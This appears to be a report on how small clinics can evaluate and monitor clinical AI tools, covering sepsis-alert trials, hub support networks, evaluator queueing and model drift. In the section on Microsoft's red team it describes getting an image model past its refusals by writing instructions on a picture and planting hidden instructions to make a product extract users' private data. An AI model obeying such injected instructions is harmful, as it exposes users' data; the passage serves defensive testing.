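The Cleveland alert did help. Besides getting antibiotics sooner, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days in the other group, as Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, report. Deaths also fell, from 25 among 313 patients to 13 among 285. However, Tarabichi (2021), in *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, gives a p-value of 0.086 for that difference. In other words, if the alert had no effect on deaths, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9 times in 100. The alert may have saved lives,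 but the trial was too small to show it. (Tarabichi is also one of the many co-authors of the paper by Gulamali and colleagues.)

Stanford's trial gave mixed results on its sepsis alert. The final analysis, published in 2019, found no significant benefit. An earlier conference abstract about the same trial, *An Electronic Health Record Based Severe Sepsis Alert*, used a different main measure, whether patients got all four recommended steps within three hours. In the alert group, 14.7% did, compared with 10.3% of the others, a statistically significant gain. The hospital also ended the randomisation early, with far fewer patients than planned, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

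The Stanford alert also had less chance to help, because about two-thirds of the patients were already on antibiotics when it went off. In Cleveland, an earlier check had found that the alert came before antibiotics in 54% of cases. The difference is partly due to the staff and their routine. Even an accurate alert is of little use where doctors have usually spotted the problem already.

Epic's sepsis model is a better example for comparing the same product at two hospitals. In a 2021 analysis of past cases, the University of Michigan found that the model would have missed many patients with sepsis while raising many alarms, according to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. This doesn't contradict Cleveland's more favorable result, because Michigan measured how well the model identified sepsis on its own, while Cleveland measured whether staff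 did better when they could see its alerts. A model could do poorly on Michigan's measure and still help a busy emergency team.

Evidence from other hospitals does little to resolve this. The review *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* covered 22 studies with 19,580 patients, but only one was a randomised trial.

### Running a tool silently first

Before the trial, MetroHealth ran Epic's model silently for nine months, calculating scores without displaying alerts. This is a fairly safe way to do part of a local evaluation, because nobody acts on the results. Tarabichi reports a sensitivity of 89.5% and a specificity of 68.4% for death or at least three days in intensive care among patients with suspected infection. Of the alarms, 27% were correct. Epic's own figure was 16%, but Epic defined sepsis differently, so we can infer little from the gap about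 how the patients differed.

By the formula above, MetroHealth's numbers imply that about 12% of the patients had one of those outcomes. On a ward where only 3% did, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 8% of alarms correct, or more than eleven false alarms for each correct one. Staff there could reasonably reject a tool that Cleveland's pharmacists liked.

A silent run can also expose a fault in the model itself. Balu and Hasan describe a model that Duke built to predict sepsis in children. It had done well on stored records, including 6,545 hospital visits from a period later than those used to train it. The team then ran it silently on 1,475 visits over two months. It raised 30 alarms a day, where the team had expected 2, and flagged almost every patient in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

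Balu and Hasan attribute the problem to label leakage, the mistake of training a model on information that gives away the answer. When the team removed one processing step and retrained the model, a score for how well its alarms identified true cases fell from 0.483 to 0.01 out of a possible 1, so almost all of its apparent skill had come from the leak.

Duke has far more expertise than a community clinic, but its tests on stored records still missed the fault. Noticing that something was wrong took no more skill than counting to 30. A local evaluator could do the counting and call the hub, whose specialists would look for the cause.

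### The Health AI Partnership's five sites

The Health AI Partnership's Practice Network is the fullest attempt to share this kind of expertise among smaller American providers. The partnership started in April 2022 with ten healthcare organisations and four other partners, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Empowering Healthcare with Responsible AI*. The partnership's staff and researchers drew on nearly 90 interviews to identify eight decisions a provider faces with an AI tool. These run from choosing a problem worth solving, through testing the tool in its intended setting, to updating it or switching it off.

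In 2024 the partnership launched the Practice Network, a 12-month programme with philanthropic funding, to help five providers work through those decisions. Four are federally qualified health centres (community clinics that serve mainly poorer patients with the help of federal grants), and the fifth is a community hospital. Each site chose its own tool. *HIMSS Forum Reveals how Under-resourced Health Systems Plan to Use AI* (Stewart, 2025) names the five sites and describes three of the projects.

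| Site | Tool | Difficulties or changes |
|---|---|---|
| San Ysidro Health, California | Screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness | An earlier attempt at AI had failed |
| North Country HealthCare, Arizona | Note-writing tool | Weak internet and an outdated record system |
| Health Center of Southeast Texas | Note-writing tool | Rapid growth |
| Community-University Health Care Center, Minnesota | Predictive tool for operations | The tool was late, so staff worked on rules for future AI projects |
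| WakeMed, North Carolina | Apparently a tool from the vendor of its record system | Little public detail |

The sites' specialist help came from several organisations. Fierce Healthcare reports monthly office hours with the Mayo Clinic and the law firm DLA Piper, check-ins with mentors from the health system Kaiser Permanente, and advice from Duke's technologists. Gulamali and colleagues also report monthly sessions on good practice for all hubs and spokes. The Center for Care Innovations' *AI in Action*, a separate monthly series for clinics that serve poorer patients, was still running in August 2026.

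An evaluation expert could not have fixed much of what held the sites back. North Country runs 13 small rural clinics, and Jennifer Cortes, the doctor who led its project, told Fierce Healthcare that they had trouble connecting to the internet almost daily. The clinics also had to replace their record system, and their chief information officer and compliance director both left while they were working with the partnership. Cortes was grateful that the partnership could review some documents in the meantime, but a hub cannot repair a clinic's wifi or find the money for a new record system. Sonia Tucker, San Ysidro's vice president for population health, also blamed her own organization for its failed first attempt. "It wasn't the vendor, it was us," she told the forum that Stewart attended.

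Staff at the Minnesota centre used the delay to build what Health AI Partnership's *Beyond the Hype* calls a foundation for governing AI, so that they could assess later tools with more confidence. That foundation may be more useful than the original tool, though a programme that measured success by the number of tools in use would count the outcome as a failure.

### Coordination and local roles

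Gulamali and colleagues want to turn the pilot into a national system, with coordinating centres between the hubs and the spokes. A centre would meet each spoke, work out what it needs, find hubs that can supply it and check the quality of their help. In the paper's example, a community hospital that wants a sepsis tool might need a medical centre that has already installed one, a law firm for the contract and a university for staff training. Hubs could specialise by type of service, by medical use or by type of provider, and spokes could still make their own arrangements. In the pilot, the partnership does most of this coordination itself.

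Each spoke would keep a core team with five roles.

| Role | Main work |
|---|---|
| Project management | Keeps the project on schedule and coordinates everyone involved |
| IT team | Connects the tool to the record system and extracts data for testing |
| Analytics team | Evaluates the tool before, during and after its introduction, and watches for gradual changes in performance |
| Clinical champion | Judges whether the tool meets a real need and wins the support of colleagues |
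| Senior executive sponsor | Decides how important the project is and provides staff and money |

This team seems to fit a hospital better than a small clinic, which may have no analyst. Gulamali and colleagues therefore allow outsiders from hubs or professional firms to fill gaps in the team. By the rule at the start of this section, analytics is the easiest role to share, because the methods are the same everywhere and the clinic can send data. The clinical champion and executive sponsor need authority over their own colleagues, which an outsider rarely has. If doctors sign drafts without reading them, the clinical champion probably has to notice and persuade them to stop.

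None of the five roles needs to be a new post. Center for Care Innovations' *Navigating the AI Landscape for the Health Care Safety Net* summarises advice to retrain existing staff, for example in IT, compliance and legal work, instead of hiring a dedicated AI team. This is sensible for a clinic with little money, but North Country's departures show the risk. When someone who holds two of the five roles leaves, the clinic loses much of its ability to evaluate AI.

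Gulamali and colleagues also propose that a capable spoke could become a hub and train others. They list the rules for this change as an open question and don't yet say what the spoke would have to prove first.

### From five sites to thousands

The United States has about 1,500 community health centres and 6,200 hospitals, according to Gulamali and colleagues. *NACHC, eClinicalWorks Partner to Advance AI at Community Health Centers*, in Healthcare Innovation, gives 1,512 health centres. The pilot's five sites are about 1 in 1,540 of these organisations. Some of the others need no help, but Sendak guesses that at least 90% to 95% lack the necessary expertise and infrastructure.

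At this scale, the time needed to reach every site depends heavily on whether spokes can become hubs. If one programme takes on five new sites a year and none of them trains another, reaching all 7,700 would take 1,540 years. If one in five sites becomes a hub after its first year, and every hub takes on five new sites a year, the number of hubs would double annually and the network would reach every site in 11 years. If every site became a hub, it would take five years.

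Even the 11-year figure is optimistic. The pilot's "hub" was several large hospitals and a law firm. After a year with them, a rural clinic may be able to look after its own tool but not to teach five others. National growth would probably depend much more on recruiting institutions that already have the expertise, such as university hospitals, than on turning small clinics into hubs.

The partnership's evidence can't yet show how much help a site needs. In October 2025 Gulamali and colleagues wrote that a rigorous independent evaluation of the pilot was under way, with findings not yet available. No evaluation appears to have been published by early October 2026. Public accounts of the programme come mainly from its organisers and participants, and describe plans and obstacles in far more detail than results. They don't show whether the five sites now test their tools better than similar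 providers that had no help.

### Should capacity come before compliance?

Gulamali and colleagues argue that governments should help providers to evaluate AI before requiring them to do so. If a law required local testing, a large hospital could assign its data scientists to the job, but a small clinic with no such staff would have to give up the tool. Poorer patients would then miss out on the benefits of AI that richer patients get. They cite earlier federal programmes that paid experts to help small practices adopt electronic records and telehealth, and they want clinics to get similar support before taking on complex duties.

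They want future programmes to measure safe and effective use as well as the number of tools that clinics adopt. They expect good support to lead some clinics to drop tools that aren't worth the money.

One objection to building capacity first is that patients are exposed to untested tools in the meantime. This has already happened at North Country, where many clinicians were using free versions of ChatGPT and of Freed, another AI product, on their own before the clinics had an official tool. Waiting for the clinics to develop expertise would not have protected those patients. The argument for capacity first also includes no deadline, and with five sites in the first programme, the wait could be very long.

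A requirement can also create capacity. A clinic's managers may find money for an analyst only when the alternative is a fine.

A rule about local testing would not necessarily have stopped North Country's clinicians. They were using free products, so there was no purchase for a regulator or manager to review, and a strict rule might have led them to hide their use. Cortes looked for an organised approach because she expected people to use AI anyway and wanted some guardrails around it. Her case supports the paper's claim that a clinic needs practical help, but it also suggests that the clinic needed some simple rules right away.

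The two sides are arguing partly about different kinds of duty, which is easier to see once the work is divided between hub and site. Governments could require developers to disclose their test results now, since that adds no work for small clinics. They could also require every clinic to keep a list of its AI tools, record serious errors and name someone who can switch a tool off. These duties take some staff time but don't require a data scientist. But a regulator could require a full local evaluation only after a hub has offered the clinic support, with the deadline set a fixed time after that offer. Nobody seems to have tried this arrangement, so its costs are uncertain.

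The right order also depends on what patients lose without each tool. At San Ysidro, only 47% of patients with diabetes were getting screened for eye disease, according to Stewart. If a rule kept the clinics from using their screening tool for two years, about 530 of every 1,000 such patients would go unscreened unless the clinics reached them another way. The screening tool also appears to be the only device in the pilot with federal approval, so regulators have already done some of the central work. Delaying a note-writer mostly means doctors lose time, while a hurried launch could put a wrong dose in a patient's record. A clinic that can do only one proper local evaluation before launch could reasonably start the eye screening with close monitoring and delay the note-writer.

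## How many deployments can one team serve before the waits grow long?

Four evaluators who each take two weeks over an evaluation can finish at most 104 a year. If they accept that many requests, the queue will keep growing, so about 83 is more realistic. This reasoning comes from queueing theory. Nobody seems to have published waiting times for a hub that evaluates AI deployments, so the evidence on real queues comes from emergency medicine, cloud security and medical devices. The evidence from AI evaluation mostly concerns another effect of scarcity, shorter tests.

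### Why a nearly full team is so slow

Utilisation is the share of a team's capacity that existing work takes up. The four evaluators can finish two evaluations a week between them. If clinics send 1.6 requests a week, utilisation is 80%, and at 1.9 requests it is 95%.

The team needs the idle 20% to catch up after busy spells, because requests arrive unevenly and evaluators can't save unused time from a quiet week for a busy one. Suppose four extra requests arrive at once. At 80% utilisation, the team can do 0.4 additional evaluations a week, so it clears the extra work in about 10 weeks. At 95%, it can do only 0.1 and needs 40 weeks, and another busy spell will probably come before then.

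The standard formula for several servers sharing one queue is called Erlang C. Let λ be the number of requests a week, s the average length of an evaluation in weeks, and c the number of evaluators. The workload is a = λ × s, and utilisation is ρ = a ÷ c. The chance that a new request has to wait is

P = B ÷ [1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B], where B = (aᶜ/c!) ÷ (1 − ρ),

and the average wait is P × s ÷ (c − a).

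With 1.6 requests a week, a is 3.2 and B is about 21.8. The other terms in the brackets add up to 14.8, so P is 21.8 ÷ 36.6, or 0.60. The average wait is 0.60 × 2 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.5 weeks.

If each evaluator serves a separate group of clinics instead, each receives 0.4 requests a week. For one evaluator, the formula simplifies to ρ × s ÷ (1 − ρ), which gives an average wait of 8 weeks.

| Requests a week | Utilisation | Average wait, shared queue | Average wait, separate queues |
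|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1.4 | 70% | 0.7 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| 1.6 | 80% | 1.5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 1.8 | 90% | 3.9 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 1.9 | 95% | 8.9 weeks | 38 weeks |

Between the third row and the last, requests rise by 19% and the shared wait becomes six times as long. Individual waits also vary widely by chance. At 1.6 requests a week, about 40% of clinics get an evaluator immediately, while 1 in 20 waits more than six weeks.

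Because waits rise so steeply as a hub nears capacity, a hub with a long queue may need only one more evaluator. At 1.9 requests a week, a fifth evaluator would cut the average wait from about 9 weeks to less than one.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that job lengths vary widely around the average, that any evaluator can take the next job in line, and that no clinic gives up. If every evaluation took exactly two weeks, the waits would be roughly half as long. The assumption about random arrivals is more likely to err in the other direction. When the note-writer's developer releases a big update, many of its 400 clinics may ask for help in the same week. If 20 do, a team at 80% utilisation will need about 50 weeks to work off the extra requests. (The evaluators in this example also never take a holiday.)

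### When a shared queue is slower

The shared queue shortens waits because no evaluator sits idle while a clinic waits for a busy colleague. But the calculation assumes that all four evaluators are equally quick at every site. In practice, an evaluator new to a clinic has to learn its templates, its record system and which staff know how the clinic actually runs.

If unfamiliarity makes each shared evaluation 20% longer, utilisation rises from 80% to 96%, and the average wait at 1.6 requests a week rises from 1.5 weeks to about 14. The wait for evaluators with their own groups of clinics would stay at 8 weeks. Waits under the two arrangements are equal when unfamiliarity adds about 17% to each job. Nobody appears to have measured this extra time in AI evaluation, so it would help a hub to time its first and repeat visits before choosing an arrangement.

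A hospital found that sharing can be slower in practice. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013) studied the emergency department of a 162-bed hospital in northern California. Patients used to wait in one shared queue, and a doctor took on a patient only when the patient had a bed. In August 2008, part of the department began assigning each patient to a particular doctor on arrival, and each doctor managed a separate set of beds.

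According to the published version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, separate queues shortened the average stay by 17% relative to a control group, or 39 minutes for a typical patient of medium severity. The wait also fell, by 9% or four minutes, although the theory predicts a rise. Interviews and observation suggested that doctors took more responsibility for patients already assigned to them and worked harder to free the next bed. Song and colleagues had also suspected that doctors in a shared queue slow down towards the end of a shift, when a colleague will probably get the next patient. Further checks ruled out skimped care as the explanation for the shorter stays.

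This is one department, and its doctors, unlike the four evaluators in the example, looked after several patients at once. Still, evaluators also spend much of their time waiting for other people, such as a clinic manager who hasn't sent the notes. An evaluator who will deal with the same manager next year has more reason to chase the missing notes.

A sensible compromise is to give each clinic a named evaluator and let colleagues step in when that evaluator's queue passes, say, four weeks. Someone familiar with the clinic would then do most of its evaluations, and the team would keep some of the benefit of sharing.

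### How one government programme cleared its queue

The US government created FedRAMP to check the security of cloud services once, so that every federal agency could use the result. In October 2024 nearly 90 services were waiting for its final review, and the programme planned to finish 50 in the coming year. At that rate the last in line would wait 1.8 years. Consistent with this estimate, FedRAMP (2025) later reported that final authorisations had taken more than a year and sometimes nearly two.

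FedRAMP announced in July 2025 that the queue had fallen below 15 services and that a review typically took less than five weeks. It completed 144 authorisations in the financial year, according to its timeline, up from the 49 that FedScoop reports for the year before.

FedRAMP says it cleared its backlog by stopping nearly all other activity and putting almost its entire staff on reviews. Its board also narrowed the final review to checking that agencies had enough information to judge the risk themselves, instead of trying to remove all risk. This explanation is more convincing than the one from the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that runs FedRAMP, which gives much of the credit to a new, more automated route called FedRAMP 20x. That route had produced only four authorisations by July, out of more than a hundred that year (GSA, 2025).

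So part of the improvement came from more hours and part from doing less per case. The five weeks also cover only the last stage. In late 2024, a new service could expect the whole process to take two to three years after it had found an agency to sponsor it.

A ProPublica investigation is much less favorable. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, and former employees called it little more than a rubber stamp. The General Services Administration disagrees and says that reforms have strengthened oversight.

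ProPublica's main case concerns GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data. It reached FedRAMP in April 2020, and for nearly five years the reviewers asked for diagrams of how it encrypts data in transit. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, but the reviewers never got the detail they wanted. They approved the product anyway in late 2024, largely because it was already in use across Washington. Agencies had been free to use it during the review, so it became harder to reject as the review went on.

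An evaluation hub could easily end up in the same position. If the clinic starts using the note-writer while it waits for an evaluator, the doctors will have reorganised their afternoons around it by the time one arrives. A hub that allows early use should probably limit it, for example to five doctors who agree to check every draft, and set a date when permission ends unless the evaluation is complete.

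FedRAMP's short queue may not last. FedRAMP (2026) reported that nearly 30 providers applied for a listing in under 30 days after it opened the new route to the public in July. A listing only marks the start of a provider's preparation. But if providers kept applying at that pace and half went on to seek certification, FedRAMP would receive about 180 certification applications a year, more than it completed in its record year. In 2025, it had nearly ten full-time posts open and named hiring and keeping qualified staff as its biggest risk.

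### Medical devices and the applicant's share of the delay

In the European Union, most medical devices that carry more than minor risk need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess them. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed all 53 notified bodies in March. Among those that had certified both a product and its maker's quality management system, 92% typically took at least 13 months after signing the contract, and 41% took at least 19.

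Adding assessors does not seem to have shortened these times. There were 39 notified bodies in March 2023. The *Notified Body Survey on Certificates and Applications under the Medical Devices/IVD Regulation* summarises an earlier round, in which 71% needed 13 months or more. This comparison is weak because it counts organisations regardless of size, and because early rounds could include only applications that had finished quickly. Output did grow. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that the number of certificates rose by 45% in 2025, from 11,292 to 16,453.

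Much of the delay is on the manufacturers' side. In the *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*, manufacturers accounted for 58% of the time on average in early 2025, and notified bodies for 42%. For a certificate that takes 15 months, that is about nine months and six months. If notified bodies worked twice as fast, the total would fall only to about 12 months.

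Other answers support this. Only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of submissions arrived complete. In the previous round, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 of 52 were accepting new clients, and that 48 had manufacturers who asked to submit their files late. The notified bodies reported these figures themselves, and manufacturers might give a different account.

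The easiest improvement for a hub may therefore be to refuse to start until the clinic is ready. A short checklist could include a sample of notes, permission to share them, a clinician to grade errors and a date when an observer may visit. Someone with a few days' training could check it. Without this check, an evaluator could start work and have to stop two days later because nobody had asked the privacy officer.

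### When scarcity shortens the test

A queue forms only if people have to wait for the result. If a developer or deployer can go ahead without the evaluation, a shortage of evaluators is more likely to lead to a less thorough test that finishes on time.

This is happening to organisations that test the most advanced models. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model with a usage cap, so they could not run large tests in the time they had. The article does not say how many testers this affected or which models. It is the best public evidence on the point, but it relies on the accounts of a handful of people.

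More evaluators would not necessarily help these testers. If five people share a capped connection, adding a sixth only means they reach the cap sooner. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. A company may not invite back a tester who insists on three more weeks.

A test that is too short is also harder to notice than a long wait. The clinic's full test required 299 notes without a serious error, which took about 50 hours to check. In 10 hours, an evaluator could check only 60. A tool that makes a serious error in 1% of notes would pass the full test 5% of the time and the short one 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). In both cases, the clinic's manager might read "no serious errors found" in the report.

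A hub can therefore report short waiting times by testing less. Anyone who judges it on speed should also ask how large each test was, and the hub could refuse to give a verdict on tests below a minimum size. That minimum would lengthen the queues. For a tool that could put a wrong dose in a patient's record, a wait of a few weeks is probably less harmful than an inadequate test, provided that the clinic doesn't use the tool in the meantime.

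Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that testing shouldn't be concentrated just before release, because a sufficiently capable and misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. His argument applies to developers' most powerful systems and hardly at all to an AI that writes a clinic's notes. But spreading tests throughout development would also ease the rush before each release.

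### Sorting, reusing and reserving

Several remedies can shorten a queue without hiring. The table applies the formula to the busy team above, with four evaluators and 1.9 requests a week.

| Change | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9 weeks |
| Urgent quarter of requests goes first | 0.6 weeks for urgent requests, 11.7 for the rest |
| Earlier results answer 0.3 requests a week | 1.5 weeks |
| Each evaluation takes 20% less time | 0.9 weeks |
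| A fifth evaluator joins | 0.8 weeks |

Sorting requests by risk, or triage, greatly shortens the wait for urgent cases, but clinics with low-risk tools wait longer. The average wait stays at 8.9 weeks because the amount of work is the same. To shorten the average wait, the hub has to give some requests a shorter test or none at all.

Microsoft's internal AI red team, which looks for failures by imitating attackers and ordinary users, sorts systems in roughly this way. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team first asks what a system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't read a certain text encoding doesn't need testing against attacks hidden in that encoding. The same model is far more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories. The second question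 is more useful for a hub because the clinic's manager can answer it without technical knowledge.

Triage depends on honest and competent answers, though. A clinic has a reason to call its tool low-risk if it wants the tool quickly, or high-risk if it wants an early place in the queue. The hub could fully evaluate a random sample of the "low-risk" tools each year to see how often the label was wrong. It also needs to set a maximum wait, or the least urgent clinics may never reach the front of the queue.

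Reusing earlier results saves evaluators from repeating work. In its 2025 financial year, FedRAMP counted 350 cases in which an agency approved a service based on an existing authorisation, more than twice the number of new authorisations. If 50 clinics ask a hub whether the note-writer confuses drug names, the hub can give them all the same answer the same day. The answer holds only for the version and settings that the hub tested. GCC High shows the danger of reusing an incomplete review, because other agencies could rely on a government listing while the reviewers' questions were still open. A reused result should come with a plain statement of what the evaluators did not manage to check.

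Product changes create a separate queue for review. FedRAMP used to require approval for significant changes, and a few overburdened agency security teams delayed the requests. An industry group complained in 2023 that a request took 4 to 12 months. Under a new option, a provider can make such changes and notify its customers instead of seeking approval. That is reasonable for software whose behaviour is fairly predictable. But even a minor change to a generative tool might alter how it handles drug names, so the hub would still need to test each new version itself.

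Reserved capacity means keeping someone free for emergencies, such as a clinic whose tool has just recorded the wrong allergy. In a small team, this makes other requests wait much longer. At 1.2 ordinary requests a week, setting aside one evaluator out of four raises their average wait from 0.4 weeks to 2.2. At 1.6 requests a week, the queue grows without end because the remaining three evaluators can finish only 1.5. A small team loses less by letting emergencies jump the queue, or by giving the reserved person work that can stop at any moment, such as improving the test software.

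FedRAMP tried another method in the second trial of its new route, limiting the first group to three providers so that it could meet faster deadlines, according to its review of the trial. This keeps the official wait short, but the providers who did not get a place are still waiting and are not included in any statistic. A hub that closes its list should publish how many clinics it turned away.

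### Automation and Microsoft's red team

The case for shared test software rests on the fourth row of the table, which shows that a busy team benefits almost as much from saving a fifth of the time on each evaluation as from adding another evaluator. Some tests are also very expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that one proposed cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws that sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

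FedRAMP found that reviews went much faster when providers sent evidence in a consistent, machine-readable form and explained what each item was for. Assessors liked the approach but were still unsure how deep their testing should go.

Microsoft's red team, which the company set up in 2018, is the best-documented example of one AI testing team that serves many products. Between 2021 and October 2024 it carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, or roughly 20 operations a year. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that fully manual testing became impractical as the number of products and the range of risks in each grew. The team therefore built PyRIT, an open-source tool that automates parts of the work. They say PyRIT helped the team find important weaknesses faster and cover more risks.

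The team saves time, too, by only looking for problems and leaving the staff who build each product to fix them. It also prefers simple attacks, which often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. One image-reading model usually refused when testers typed a request for illegal content, but often complied when they wrote the same kind of instructions on top of a picture. Anyone could repeat that test once a specialist had thought of it.

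Devising attacks is harder to automate. In one operation, the team wrote prompts by hand in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions. They then planted hidden instructions that made the product write a program that used those functions, and ran the program to extract users' private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the human element of red teaming crucial.

The Microsoft team's report omits the information that would be most useful to a hub: staff numbers, waiting times, hours per operation, and how many Microsoft products launched without the team's attention. The team is also describing its own work and its own tool. The report shows that one team can test a hundred products over several years, but it does not indicate whether this was enough.

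The team tests products, not the sites that use them, so the comparison is encouraging mainly for a hub's central work. The local work still needs specialist time, but perhaps less than two weeks per clinic. If the common test, ready-made software and a trained local evaluator cut that time to an assumed two days, four evaluators at 80% utilisation could cover 416 clinics a year, with an average wait of about a day and a half. Much of the work from the other eight working days would fall to the clinic's own staff. A mistake in the common test would also affect all 416 clinics.

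## How often should specialists return to a deployment?

If each visit takes two weeks and each clinic needs only one a year, four evaluators can cover about 83 clinics. How often a clinic needs a visit depends on how often the tool develops faults, how much harm an unnoticed fault does and what a visit costs. With assumed figures for the note-writing tool, a simple formula gives one visit about every seven months, or every fourteen if the clinic's own staff catch most faults straight away. The formula comes from research on machine maintenance, and nobody appears to have tested it on AI evaluation. The evidence that tools change after launch does come from AI, mostly from hospital prediction models and experiments on language models.

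### Why one evaluation is not enough

A clinic's note-writing tool that passed its evaluation in January could be unsafe by June. The developer may have replaced its language model, or doctors may have started using it for referral letters, which nobody tested. The clinic may also be seeing different patients.

*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a guide for radiologists, calls a loss of performance after launch "model decay" and attributes it to changes in the data. The mix of patients can change, for example as a population ages. A disease can become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. The same signs can also lead to a different diagnosis if a hospital changes its diagnostic rules.

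*Beyond P-Values* (2026) warns that staff can add to the problem by using the tool. If nurses treat patients as soon as an alarm sounds, fewer of those patients go on to develop the condition, so correct alarms start to look false.

### How hospital prediction models hold up

A prediction model can become worse at ranking patients or lose its calibration. It ranks patients well if those who fall ill usually have higher scores than those who don't. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who falls ill scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill.

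In several long studies, ranking deteriorated much less than calibration. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to a hospital near Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then tested it quarter by quarter on 455,496 visits from the next six years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes two older examples. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested six models at two German hospitals.

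| What the model predicts | Test period | Ranking | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission, Perth | 2018–2023 | AUROC averaged 0.875, against 0.860 in training | Predicted beds were wrong by 0.5 a day in the best quarter and 13 in the worst |
| Kidney injury, US veterans' hospitals | Up to 2012, on a model from 2003 | Fairly stable at about 0.75 | Overestimated the risk more and more |
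| Death after heart surgery, Britain and Ireland | 2001–2011 | Not compared here | Predicted 5.6% against an actual 4.1% at the start, and 7.6% against 2.8% at the end |
| Delirium, sepsis and kidney injury, Germany | 2018 or 2019 to 2021 | No significant change | Shifted for delirium and sepsis, but not for kidney injury |

The heart surgery model went from overestimating deaths by about a third to predicting nearly three times as many as occurred. A hospital that checked only the ranking could easily miss this decline. A local evaluator with a spreadsheet could detect it by comparing the total predicted deaths with the actual count every month.

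The German results are more reassuring because the shift in calibration did not make the models less useful for decisions, and the pandemic brought no surge in alerts. But the team was testing models it had built, and it included staff of a health software company. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues also cite a hospital elsewhere that shut down a sepsis model after its alert rate more than doubled in the pandemic. In Perth, most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, and the worst quarter coincided with Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave. A hub therefore can't assume that models decay at the same speed at every site or in every year.

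More frequent attention doesn't always help. Williams and colleagues tried retraining the Perth model every three months and every six months. Both schedules cut the average daily error from 7.4 beds to between 4 and 4.5, with no significant difference between them.

Moving from stored data to live use can also cause a shift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 stored mammograms. But a trial run at 12 sites, which did not affect patients' care, showed that the team had to reset the score at which the system flags a scan.

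According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, American and European regulators urge hospitals to monitor their models but don't specify how to detect a decline. Each hospital or hub therefore has to choose its own method.

### What changes when a language model changes

A developer can replace a language model overnight, and a better average score can hide answers that got worse. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by asking each model 900 questions, 50 times each, that tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the chance of a correct answer fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

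In every test, each upgrade made the model reliably worse on between 4.4% and 15% of the questions. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, for example, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but the new model did worse on 8.3% of the questions. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so the share would probably be smaller in routine work.

Some of the damage was to formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions, but the gap almost disappeared when the scoring ignored small differences in layout. Those differences may matter a great deal to the clinic, because the record system might fail to copy the correct allergies from a draft that lists them under a slightly different heading.

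Changes can also arrive without notice:

- *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on one dated version of GPT-4o. A strong effect appeared in May 2026 and was absent from all eight runs in June. The researchers inferred a silent update, but this is a single case.
- *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a change in a Claude model that Anthropic says it does not update. The model used extended reasoning in 59% of runs in June and in all of them later. The researchers concluded that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because the software that runs the model can change too.
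- In a small manual study, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from a Claude model passed every test one day and failed a security test the next.

However, much apparent change is ordinary variation. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared chatbots' scores for the same presidential actions over 25 days. For most models, scores 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points, but most of that difference had appeared after one day. Scores from different models on the same day differed by more than this. A clinic that reruns ten consultations once after an update would therefore have trouble telling a new fault from chance variation.

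None of these studies shows how often an update causes a serious fault in a working tool. A hub needs that rate to plan its visits, so for now it has to guess or keep its own records.

### A formula for the interval

Suppose a specialist visits a clinic every T years and each visit costs c. Visits then cost c ÷ T a year. Faults arise at random, at an average rate of r a year, and each lasts until the next visit. A fault is equally likely to arise early or late in the interval, so on average it lasts T ÷ 2. If an unnoticed fault costs h a year, faults cost r × h × T ÷ 2 a year. The total is

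c/T + rhT/2.

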